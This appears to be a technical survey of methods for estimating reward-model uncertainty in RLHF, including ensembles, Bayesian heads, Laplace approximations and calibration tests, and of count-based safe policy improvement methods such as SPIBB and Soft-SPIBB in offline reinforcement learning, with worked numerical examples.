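The standard deviation of a single score is typically around two points for every kind of prompt, but the uncertainty in the difference between two responses' scores on the same prompt varies widely. On reasoning prompts, almost all the disagreement is an offset that cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The variance of the differences is 26 times as high on chat prompts as on reasoning prompts, yet a limit based on single scores would restrain the policy slightly more on reasoning.

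One remedy is to subtract each member's average score over the responses to a prompt before comparing members. Another is to centre each member's scores on zero during training. *RewardUQ* does this by adding a term that penalises the square of r(y⁺) + r(y⁻), and describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

### How many members are enough

A variance computed from a few ensemble members is very noisy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that, for normally distributed scores, its relative standard error is √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of members. That is 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members.

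With five ensemble members and a true variance of 1, the estimated variance falls between 0.12 and 2.79 in 95% of cases. About one response in sixteen gets an estimate below a fifth of the true value. These responses are especially dangerous in training because a method that holds back uncertain responses will let them through.

Banerjee's group simulated problems with known variances that differed by a factor of up to 50. They restrained movement more where the estimated variance was higher, and counted how often the resulting policy was no better than the reference. This happened in 0.8% of cases with the exact variances, 1.0% with estimates from twenty members, 2.3% with five and 5.2% with three. Ignoring the variances gave 3.4%, which was better than using estimates from three members.

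### Full ensembles, shared networks and adapters

The most direct way to get K ensemble members is to fine-tune K complete reward models. With five 7-billion-parameter models, that means training 35 billion parameters and running all of them whenever the policy needs a score. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not run PPO with even three full 7-billion-parameter reward models, because they would have had to load all three at once.

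A full ensemble can reveal uncertainty in every layer that fine-tuning changes. It cannot reveal errors that all members share, and members that start from the same pretrained network may share many. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, which appears as disagreement between members, and an invisible part, which does not. Across a range of language models, disagreement shrank with the number of parameters N as N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by only about 17% to 37%. The invisible part shrank faster, so ensembles of larger models capture a greater share of the epistemic uncertainty. These results are for models that predict text, and reward models may behave differently.

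An ensemble takes much less computation if its members share one network and differ only in their final layer, or head, which turns the network's internal summary of a response into a score. With five members and a 7-billion-parameter network, the heads add about 20,000 parameters. Banerjee's group built its ten reward models this way. They first trained Gemma-2B-it, a small open model, with a single head on about 50,000 comparisons, which took 51 hours. They then attached nine more heads, froze the network and trained the ten heads for another 7 hours. Each head has 2,048 weights.

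The ten heads disagree because they started from different values and trained for only half a pass through the data. For a linear head on a frozen network, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so long training would bring every head to the same weights in all directions that the comparisons cover. Short training left traces of the starting values, especially in directions where few comparisons corrected them. The spread between heads is therefore a reasonable sign of missing data, but its size also depends on how widely the starting values varied and when training stopped. It doesn't measure uncertainty about the network's summary, because all ten heads use the same one.

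Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that freezes each large weight matrix W of the network and adds a trainable product UV of two thin matrices. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix W has about 4.2 million entries, while U and V at rank 16 have 65,536 in total, or 1.6% as many. Each ensemble member gets its own adapters and head, so members can differ in how they represent a response as well as in how they score it. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone did not work well on a network that had not been trained to predict rewards, so they first trained the whole network with several heads on one set of comparisons, then trained separate adapters on another.

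Because adapters make only small changes to the same network, their outputs can be too similar. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counter this by stacking the members' V matrices into one matrix and favoring a high ratio of its nuclear norm to its Frobenius norm during training. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches in different directions, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two members each have a V with the single row (1, 0), the stacked matrix has singular values √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, and the ratio rises to 1.41. Five members built this way on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 required training only 1.25% of its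 parameters, though computing the ratio adds time.

Zhai's group then trained policies and tracked the reward model's uncertainty about their responses. With an ordinary LoRA ensemble, uncertainty rose sharply by the time the KL divergence reached about 50, which made good responses hard to distinguish from those of policies pushed to between 50 and 100. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range, which is a more useful signal. But engineers choose how far the term pushes the members' weights apart, and nothing in it ensures that the resulting disagreement matches the size of the reward model's errors.

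### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian method keeps one reward model and calculates which other settings of its weights the data would also support. This is simplest for the final layer. The reward is θᵀφ(y), where φ(y) is the frozen network's feature vector for response y and θ holds the final layer's weights. The prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/κ.

Each comparison then adds evidence about the direction in which its two responses differ, d = φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻). The loss on that comparison is −log σ(θᵀd). Differentiating it twice with respect to θ gives p(1 − p) · ddᵀ, where p is the predicted probability of the choice people made. Adding these terms to the prior gives a matrix of all the evidence:

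A = κI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) · d_i d_iᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The posterior, meaning the distribution of θ given the data, is approximately normal with covariance A⁻¹, so the reward of a response has variance

φᵀA⁻¹φ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model assigns both outcomes equal probability and 0.09 when it assigns one of them 90%, so comparisons with closer probabilities get more weight.

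Suppose there are two features, clarity and legal content, and κ = 1. The data contain 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of clarity and four between responses that differ by one unit of legal content. All of these comparisons are close calls. Then A is diagonal, with entries 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26 and 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. A clear response with no legal content, φ = (1, 0), has a variance of 1/26, or about 0.04. A clear response with a lot of legal content, φ = (1, 3), has a variance of 1/26 + 9/2, or about 4.54.

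The same formula gives the variance of the reward difference between two responses when applied to the difference of their feature vectors. Comparing (1, 3) with (0, 3) gives (1, 0) and a variance of 0.04, even though each response alone has a variance of at least 4.5. The reward model's estimate of the value of heavy legal content is very uncertain, but the model can reliably identify the clearer of two legal answers. The covariance of any two responses is φᵀA⁻¹φ′. An ensemble can also be used to estimate covariances, but with five members the estimated matrix has a rank of at most four, so for 16 responses many combinations of changes would wrongly appear to have no uncertainty.

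The method adds little computation. Hahami and colleagues note that it needs one pass through the network and one matrix-vector multiplication. With 2,048 features, the multiplication adds about 4 million operations, compared with billions for the network itself.

*RewardUQ* leaves the factors p(1 − p) out of the formula, so that updating A with new comparisons takes little compute. Since no factor exceeds 0.25, each comparison then counts at least four times as much. In the example, the diagonal of A becomes 101 and 5, and the variance of the response (1, 3) falls from 4.54 to 1.81. Anyone who uses this shortcut has to rescale the result.

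The main weakness of a Bayesian last layer is that it ignores epistemic uncertainty in the network's representation, a limitation noted in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). If the network gives a fluent but false answer nearly the same features as a correct one, the false answer gets the same low variance.

### Laplace approximations over more of the network

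The calculation above is a Laplace approximation. One trains the model as usual, measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values, and takes the inverse of this curvature as the covariance of a normal distribution over the weights. The method works for any set of weights, but a normal distribution has a single peak, so it misses very different weight settings that fit equally well.

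For weights deeper in the network, the gradient g of the reward replaces the features, and the variance becomes gᵀA⁻¹g. Suppose a single weight has a curvature of 50, so its variance is 1/50 = 0.02. If raising this weight by one unit changes the reward of one response by 0.5 and of another by 5, their variances are 0.5² × 0.02 = 0.005 and 5² × 0.02 = 0.5. A response has a high variance when its score depends strongly on weights that the data determine poorly.

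The curvature matrix is hard to use because it is so large. For the 65,536 adapter weights in the earlier example, it would have 4.3 billion entries, and a network has many such adapters. Laplace-LoRA, one of the Bayesian adapter methods included in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), approximates the curvature with Kronecker products of much smaller matrices. The method works on a finished reward model without retraining.

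Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied this method to reward models in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. To show how badly a single score can mislead, they gave an example of a response that repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality" and received a learned reward of 7.1 but a gold reward of −0.9. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then applied best-of-n sampling to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. The estimated uncertainty grew with the KL divergence, as it should, and subtracting it from the reward reduced overoptimisation. They did not train a policy against the Bayesian reward model, so all the responses came from the reference policy.

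Yang's group also combined the method with an ensemble, calculating a Laplace variance for each of the K members and dividing the sum by K². That formula assumes independent errors and leaves out the disagreement between members. If two members score a response 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1, the formula gives 0.5. Treating them as equally likely to be right gives a variance of 1 + 25 = 26, where 25 is the squared distance of each score from the mean.

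A later paper, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), treats the reward as an unknown quantity instead of relying on fixed weights, and infers its distribution from a few examples in the prompt.

### Models that output a mean and a variance

The network can also output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, with both trained on the comparisons. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) treat each reward as normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, so the difference between two rewards is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². They average the Bradley–Terry probability over that distribution to predict the preference. If the means differ by 2, the predicted probability that the response with the higher mean is preferred is 88% when both standard deviations are 0 and 73%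 when both are 2. Training lowers the variance where predictions are right and raises it where they are wrong.

This takes hardly more compute than an ordinary reward model, but it is unclear what kind of uncertainty the variance represents. Two mean rewards 0.98 points apart with no variance also give a prediction of 73%, so we cannot tell from a single comparison whether the rewards are uncertain or just close together. For this reason, *RewardUQ* classes the variance as aleatoric, treating it as extra noise in the choice.

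Sun and colleagues measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found σ alone misleading, because the same spread matters less when the means are far apart. For two distributions with the same σ, the overlap is e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8σ²)). With σ = 1, it is 0.61 for means two points apart and 0.14 for means four points apart. During policy training, they average each response's overlap with recent responses and treat a high average as high uncertainty.

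Under this measure, an implausibly high score counts as almost certain, even though such scores are a typical sign of overoptimisation. For example, a response whose mean is 7 when the others lie near 0 has an overlap of only 0.002. Comparing each response only with recent ones reduces the problem if scores rise gradually.

Sun's group trained on four public sets of comparisons and tested their uncertainty estimates in two ways. When they reversed a growing share of the labels, the uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the opposite preference became the consistent one. A five-member ensemble did not show this pattern, which is expected because label noise is aleatoric. In the second test, which is more relevant to trust regions, the model was less uncertain on RewardBench chat prompts than on unfamiliar mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese data, while the ensemble was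 about equally uncertain on all of them. However, the group measured the ensemble's uncertainty by the spread of single scores, so offsets between members may have hidden a real difference, as they did on RewardBench.

### Testing calibration

None of these methods guarantees that its numbers have the right size. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among pairs where it gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, people prefer the first response about 70% of the time. The usual test takes comparisons that the model has not trained on, groups them into bins by predicted probability, and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

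ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |observed frequency_m − average prediction_m|

where n_m of the n comparisons fall in bin m. If 100 pairs have a prediction of 90% and the favoured response wins 80 times, and another 100 have a prediction of 60% and it wins 60 times, the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. One should enter every pair in both orders. Otherwise the preferred response always comes first, and the observed frequency is 100% in every bin.

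Rescaling often improves calibration considerably. *WildReward* (2026) converts the difference between two scores into a confidence with σ(a · difference + b). It fits a and b on half of a benchmark and measures a calibration error of 2.76% on the other half. The error can be large without attention to calibration. On RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports errors of 26.72% for a baseline model and 5.18% for its best method, after grouping scores into bad, normal and good.

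Zhai and colleagues report calibration errors of 0.515 for an ordinary reward model based on Llama 2, 0.496 for a LoRA ensemble, and 0.485 for the ensemble with the diversity term. Their best model was right 72% of the time, and a model with that accuracy would have an error of only 0.22 if it gave every pair an even chance. Their figures probably measure something other than calibration in the usual sense, so they are weak evidence that the diversity term improves calibration.

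ECE also doesn't test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, because a reward model without such an estimate can still have a low ECE. To test the estimate, *RewardUQ* turns it into an interval for each reward, from r − c·u to r + c·u, where u is the estimated standard deviation and c is a chosen multiple. The highest plausible probability that the first response is preferred uses the top of its interval and the bottom of the other response's interval, and the lowest uses the reverse. With rewards of 2 and 1, u = 0.3 for both and c = 2, the predicted probability is 73%, and the bounds are 45% and 90%. The expected bound calibration error measures how far the observed preference frequencies fall outside these bounds.

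A model could pass this test with intervals so wide that they exclude nothing, so one must also check that they are narrow enough to be useful. A test on held-out comparisons also covers only responses like those in the benchmark, and good calibration on these doesn't guarantee good calibration on the other responses the policy will produce.

### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* is the main side-by-side comparison. It covers four methods:

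- twenty small neural networks as heads on one frozen network
- eight LoRA adapters of rank 16
- a Bayesian linear head
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the last layer of a DPO-trained policy twenty times and measures the spread of the rewards that the policy implies

The researchers started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion parameters already trained to predict rewards on about 26 million comparisons. To limit compute, they ran the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench.

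To rank the methods, they call a prediction confident when the two reward intervals do not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of those that are confident. The score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right and is confident about 400 of these and 20 of the 200 it gets wrong. It scores 400/840 − 20/360 = 0.42. Being confident about another 40 wrong predictions would lower the score to 0.31.

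No method was best in every setting, and the starting network mattered more than the choice of method. The frozen-network methods did much better on models that had already learned to predict rewards. The Bayesian linear head was best in most settings, though it did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three training sets. On general models, adapters and dropout did better because they also adjust the network. This fits the weakness of a Bayesian last layer, which can only be as good as the features it receives. Most earlier studies started from general models, so their estimates were probably worse than they could have been.

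Larger models brought diminishing returns because their confident errors did not fall as fast as their confident correct predictions rose. Calibration was similar across methods. Expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, but the bound error of the ensemble of heads rose sharply on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

The researchers trained no policies, so that they could judge the estimates separately from the training algorithm. Their ranking also treats the uncertainty of each response separately. In the example with five members, intervals of ±2 standard deviations run from 0.8 to 7.2 for response 1 and from −0.4 to 6.4 for response 2. Because these overlap almost entirely, the prediction counts as unconfident, even though all five members prefer response 1 by similar margins. Centring the scores reduces such shared errors but may not remove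 them all. A trust region depends on the uncertainty of differences between scores, and the method that estimates this best may not be the one ranked first.

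## Safe reinforcement learning: limits set by how much data supports each action

An older line of work in safe reinforcement learning estimates uncertainty without a neural network, by counting how often each action appears in the data. In a typical case, an industrial controller, such as one for a gas turbine, has run for years and left a record of situations, actions and results. Engineers want a better controller but cannot safely experiment on the turbine, so they train the new policy on the record alone, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The existing controller is the reference policy.

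The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A state is a situation, such as a set of sensor readings. Each action earns a reward and leads to a new state. The return is the sum of all later rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.95, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20. The value of a policy is its average return, and Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

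Safe policy improvement aims to find a policy whose value is at most ζ below that of the reference policy, with probability at least 1 − δ. The obvious approach is to estimate from the counts where each action leads and what it earns, then compute the best policy for this estimated environment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) tested this on a five-by-five grid. The approach fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because the reference policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. If such an action ended well by chance, it looked excellent in the estimated environment. This is the same problem as overoptimisation of a reward model, except that most of the error is in the predicted consequences of actions.

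### Lowering values or restricting policies

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) divides safe policy improvement methods into two groups. Penalty methods lower the estimated value of uncertain actions and then optimise as usual. Restriction methods leave the values unchanged but limit how far the chosen policy can be from a fixed reference policy, so they define trust regions.

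Penalty methods differ mainly in how they measure uncertainty. RaMDP subtracts κ/√N(s, a) from the reward, where κ is a constant and N(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in state s in the data. R-MIN gives the worst possible value to any action that appears no more than a set number of times. DUIPI estimates the variance of each Q value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a set of plausible values from an ensemble of value networks and trains the policy to do well across that set.

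The size of the penalty can be hard to choose. On the grid, RaMDP did very well with κ = 0.003. At 0.002 and below, it behaved as if there were no penalty. At 0.004 and above, it learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving toward the goal.

### SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB

SPIBB, the restriction method that Laroche and colleagues proposed, keeps the reference policy's probability for any action that appears in the data fewer than N times in a given state. It gives the rest of the probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value. The algorithm then re-estimates the values for the new policy and repeats the process until the policy stops changing.

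A variant lets the policy reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. Although it has no safety guarantee, it did better in most of the experiments, probably because a competent reference policy tends to avoid bad actions, so the rare ones are worse than average. The advantage disappeared when the researchers collected the data with random actions instead.

SPIBB needs to know the reference policy's probabilities, though engineers can estimate them from the same data, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Its main drawback is that an action with N − 1 visits is frozen and an action with N visits is entirely free. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replaced this threshold with a budget in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, requires in every state that

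Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_ref(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s, a) is a bound on the estimation error and ε is the budget. One version of the error bound is

e(s, a) = √[ (2 / N(s, a)) · ln(2SA/δ) ]

for an environment with S states and A actions. It is in units of V_max, the largest possible size of a return. SPIBB is the special case in which e is infinite for rare actions and ε/2 for all others. The changes in probability can never add up to more than 2, so the budget then places no limit on the well-supported actions.

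Suppose there are 50 states and four actions, δ is 0.05 and V_max is 1. The error bound is then 4.24/√N. In one state, which appears 100 times in the data, the two methods give these probabilities:

| Action | Reference probability | Visits | Error bound e | Estimated value | SPIBB, N = 10 | Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
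| C | 0.16 | 16 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.04 | 4 | 2.12 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Without a restriction, the policy would always choose D because of four lucky visits. SPIBB leaves D at 0.04 and moves everything else to B. Soft-SPIBB uses its budget on the moves that gain the most value per unit of budget. The best is from C to B, which uses 1.06 + 0.77 = 1.83 of the budget per unit of probability and gains 0.30. Moving all of C's probability uses 0.29 of the budget, and the remaining 0.21 is enough to move 0.15 from A to B. Moving probability from A to D instead would gain slightly more per unit of probability but use about twice as much of the budget.

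If D's estimated value were 0.90, SPIBB would still leave D's probability at 0.04. Soft-SPIBB would use the whole budget to move probability from C to D, raising D's probability to 0.20. Soft-SPIBB therefore allows some movement towards a poorly supported action if the estimated gain is large enough.

These limits are closely related to the KL penalty. When each action's value is estimated separately from data that the reference policy collected, the estimated gain from a small policy change in a state has variance of about 2v · KL/n, where v is the variance of a single return and n is the number of visits to that state. The KL divergence does not depend on n, so a fixed KL penalty penalizes the same change equally in a state with ten visits and in one with ten thousand. Soft-SPIBB allows more movement in the state with ten thousand visits. Nadjahi and colleagues make a similar contrast with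 TRPO and PPO, whose limits do not depend on how many samples support a change.

### How the safety proof failed

Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe, but their proof assumes a limit on how fast uncertainty grows from one step to the next. For some constant κ below 1/γ, the average error bound at the next step must be at most κ times the current one, for every state and action. (This κ is unrelated to RaMDP's.) The proof adds up errors over all future steps. Each step multiplies them by κ because uncertainty grows and by γ because of discounting, so the sum is finite only if κγ is below one. With γ = 0.95, uncertainty may grow by no more than about 5% per step.

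Scholl's group found a simple counterexample. From a starting state with only one action, the system moves to one of n final states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the starting state and n is 2, each final state has about 50. The error bound is proportional to 1/√N, so it grows from 0.100 times a constant at the starting state to 0.141 times the same constant at each final state, an increase of 41%. If the visits are split unevenly, the average bound over the final states is even larger. The bound grows by a factor of at least √n on average, which violates the assumption for any γ once n is large enough. Two final states are enough for any γ above 0.71.

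The problem also arises outside artificial cases, because visits always spread out when an action can lead to many different states. Scholl's group checked the randomly generated environments from the experiments by Nadjahi and colleagues, which used a discount factor of 0.95. For discount factors above 0.6, Scholl's group found no reference policy and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere.

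The repaired algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, adds a second constraint. In every state, the new policy's average estimated value must be at least as high as the reference policy's. The estimate here is the average of the returns actually recorded after each action, all of which come from the reference policy. The new proof starts from an exact identity:

V^π − V^ref = Σ_s d(s) · Σ_a Q^ref(s, a) · [π(a|s) − π_ref(a|s)]

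where d(s) is the discounted number of times the new policy visits state s. Write each Q^ref as its estimate plus an error. The estimates contribute zero or more in every state because of the new constraint. The errors can subtract at most ε · G_max per state because of the budget, where G_max is the largest possible size of a recorded return. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so with probability at least 1 − δ

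V^π − V^ref ≥ −ε · G_max / (1 − γ)

The proof no longer needs to assume anything about how uncertainty spreads, but it does assume that the recorded returns for each action are independent. This is doubtful when the returns come from overlapping parts of one long run.

### Average results and the worst 1% of runs

An algorithm's average result can hide rare but severe failures, so Laroche's and Scholl's groups also report the mean over the worst 1% of runs. Both groups use the Random MDPs benchmark, which generates environments with 50 states and four actions per state. Each action leads to one of four possible next states, and the only reward comes from reaching a goal.

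Laroche and colleagues ran each algorithm 100,000 times, with N = 10 for SPIBB. When the reference policy's performance was 90% of the way from random to optimal, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs. When it was only 10% of the way, ordinary learning and RaMDP did best both on average and in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. A limit on distance from the reference policy is most useful when that policy is good, because changes are then more likely to make it worse.

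Scholl's group ran nine algorithms 10,000 times each, with settings tuned for performance. The penalty methods had the best average results on Random MDPs, while the restriction methods did best in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. With more data, the penalty method DUIPI overtook them in the worst 1% as well. The best restriction method was a form of Soft-SPIBB whose budget covers only increases in probability, so dropping a doubtful action uses none of it. Adv-Soft-SPIBB, the version with the repaired proof, did nearly as well as the original Soft-SPIBB.

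The group's second benchmark, Wet Chicken, simulates a boat on a river with 25 positions. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to a waterfall, but a boat that goes over returns to the start. The reference policy, which steers for the middle of the river and acts at random a tenth of the time, scores 29.8. Random actions score 20.7 and the best policy scores 43.1. RaMDP did best on average, and the restriction methods again did best in the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning did so badly in those runs that its curve fell outside the plotted range.

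DUIPI did poorly on Wet Chicken, apparently because it could not estimate variance well in an environment whose randomness differs from place to place. The original version also sometimes chose actions that had never appeared in the data. Scholl and colleagues had to forbid this explicitly, which greatly improved its performance. A count-based rule detects such actions automatically because their count is zero.

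### How much data the guarantees need

SPIBB's theorem gives the number of visits an action needs before the policy may change its probability freely. Leaving out a term for the estimated improvement, which is unknown in advance, the number is

N = [32 · V_max² / (ζ² · (1 − γ)²)] · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ)

For 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 43.6. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 · V_max therefore requires 32 × 100 × 400 × 43.6, or about 56 million, visits to each state-action pair. The factor of 400 is the square of the 20-step horizon, and the factor of 100 comes from the small permitted loss. With N = 10, as in the experiments, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is below 236 · V_max. This bound is uninformative because returns lie between −V_max and V_max, so no policy can lose more than 2 · V_max.

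The repaired Soft-SPIBB needs much less data but is still far from practical. With G_max set to 1, a budget of 0.5 in the state from the table allows a loss of 0.5/0.05 = 10, again more than is possible. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires a budget of 0.005, which would let only 0.003 of probability move from C to B. Moving all 0.16 under that budget would require error bounds 59 times smaller, and so about 3,400 times as much data, or some 340,000 visits to this one state.

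Scholl and colleagues tested settings strict enough to make the guarantees meaningful. They used Wet Chicken again, with a slightly more random reference policy that scores 29.5. They left out plain SPIBB because it would have needed roughly 2 million visits per action. They tested Adv-Soft-SPIBB with the error bound above and with a tighter one that accounts for the observed variance of the returns. Each performance figure is the mean of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

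| Steps of data | Adv-Soft-SPIBB | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, tighter error bound | Its guaranteed minimum | DUIPI | Its guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With little data, none of the methods moved much beyond the reference policy. Adv-Soft-SPIBB's guaranteed minimum of 21.5 is hardly better than acting at random, and even a million steps did not bring the policy close to the optimum. DUIPI's guarantees are much more useful, but they assume a normal distribution and use an approximate variance that ignores covariances. The guarantees were only meant to hold in 99% of runs but held in all of them, which suggests that they are too cautious.

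Later work reduced the data required. SPIBB's formula contains 2^S because it allows every action to lead to any state. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) rewrite each action as a series of steps with two possible outcomes each. The required number of visits then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to the number itself. For the example with 50 states, their simpler formula gives about 20 million visits instead of 56 million. They still call such numbers infeasible in practice.

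Another approach is to share data between states. If the chance of slipping is the same everywhere on an icy floor, every step on the ice helps to estimate it. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses this idea. In two of its environments, pooling counts reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100. In some others, pooling made the worst runs worse, because one wrong estimate affected many states at once. Raising N reduced this effect. The formal guarantee remained very loose, with a permitted loss of about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task. A reward model shares data between responses far more, so its errors are also likely to affect many responses at once.

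### When no situation occurs twice

Exact counts don't help when almost every state is new, as with sensor readings or text. Laroche's group replaced them with pseudo-counts in a helicopter navigation task. Each recorded use of an action adds 1 to that action's pseudo-count if it happened in the same state, less if it happened in a nearby state, and nothing beyond a certain distance. They combined this with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates Q values with a neural network. Ordinary DQN produced policies worse than the reference policy. With the SPIBB rule, a threshold of 1 was enough to improve the average result, and a threshold of 8 also improved the mean of the worst 10% of runs. However, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method depends on a sensible measure of distance between states. Straight-line distance works for a helicopter, but text has no equally obvious measure.

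MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, use ensembles instead. Each trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, then trains a policy inside this learned simulator. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the estimated prediction error from the reward at every simulated step. MOReL ends the simulated run with a large penalty if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Both methods penalize uncertainty about the dynamics, meaning what happens next, rather than about the reward. A chatbot that gives a single response has no unknown dynamics, so only the form of the penalty carries over to it. Wienhöft and colleagues note that methods in this family can handle large problems but often neglect whether the new policy reliably beats the old one.

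### Uncertain costs

Another branch of safe reinforcement learning lets the policy interact with its environment but limits a separate cost, such as the number of collisions. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) maximises the reward subject to a limit on the average cost and a cap on the KL divergence of each update. Its estimate of the new policy's cost is accurate only near the current policy. *ProSh* (2025) criticises this approach because the accuracy of the cost bound depends heavily on the size of the trust region, and because individual updates have no formal guarantee.

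When the cost is uncertain, recent methods tend to change the cost constraint rather than shrink the trust region, so the cap on KL divergence stays fixed. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) constrains the average cost and adds a second, stricter cost constraint. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states in a memory and raises the estimated cost of states near them. Its cap on KL divergence keeps the policy close enough to its predecessor for the memory to remain relevant. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) learns the reward and cost functions along with their epistemic uncertainty, and takes that uncertainty into account when choosing a policy. *SteinGate* (2026) requires a stricter safety test for larger policy changes. If the policy fails the test, the next update reduces the cost instead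 of raising the reward.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses the estimated cost to limit how far a policy may depart from its usual actions while it collects data. Suppose the cost limit is 10, the estimated cost is 9, and the cost rises by 4 per unit of movement in the chosen direction. The policy may then move by at most (10 − 9)/4 = 0.25 units. If the estimated cost is over the limit and rises in that direction, the policy may not move at all. If the cost falls in that direction, the policy may take the full step that the trust region allows. The algorithm also reduces the radius of the trust region when recent costs exceed the limit.

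This cap uses the average cost estimate of an ensemble and does not account for disagreement between its members. Disagreement affects only the direction of the step, steering the policy towards uncertain actions so that the system can learn from trying them. That makes sense when every trial produces new measurements of the true reward and cost, but training against a fixed reward model provides no new measurements to correct its errors. Li and colleagues also warn that the cap does not control costs effectively when the cost estimates are unreliable, especially early in training.

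### Noise in the gradient

A trust region can also adapt to uncertainty about which way to change the network's weights. TRPO estimates the gradient g, the direction in which performance improves fastest, from a sample of recent actions. It limits the size of the step with a matrix F, which gives the KL divergence that a small change in the weights θ would cause:

½ (θ − θ_old)ᵀ F (θ − θ_old) ≤ radius

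With few samples, the gradient may be mostly noise. In *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) replace F with

M = F + w·C

where C is the covariance matrix of the individual gradient samples, and the weight w shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of samples n grows. The best step is then proportional to M⁻¹g. Suppose there are two weights, both with an estimated gradient of 1, and F is the identity matrix. TRPO changes both equally. If noise adds 3 to the second diagonal entry of M, the second weight changes only a quarter as much as the first. With more data the noise term fades and the method approaches ordinary TRPO.

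The experiments compared the new method with TRPO on four simulated walking and swimming robots, with only 1,000 steps of experience per update and 50 runs per task. The mean of the worst 20% of runs was similar to TRPO's or better on every task, and average performance was no worse. With added noise that opposed the estimated gradient, the new method's average performance was 98% higher than TRPO's on one robot and 66% higher on another. TRPO also estimated F poorly from so little data. Almost 40% of its proposed updates had at least twice the intended KL divergence before a later check reduced them.

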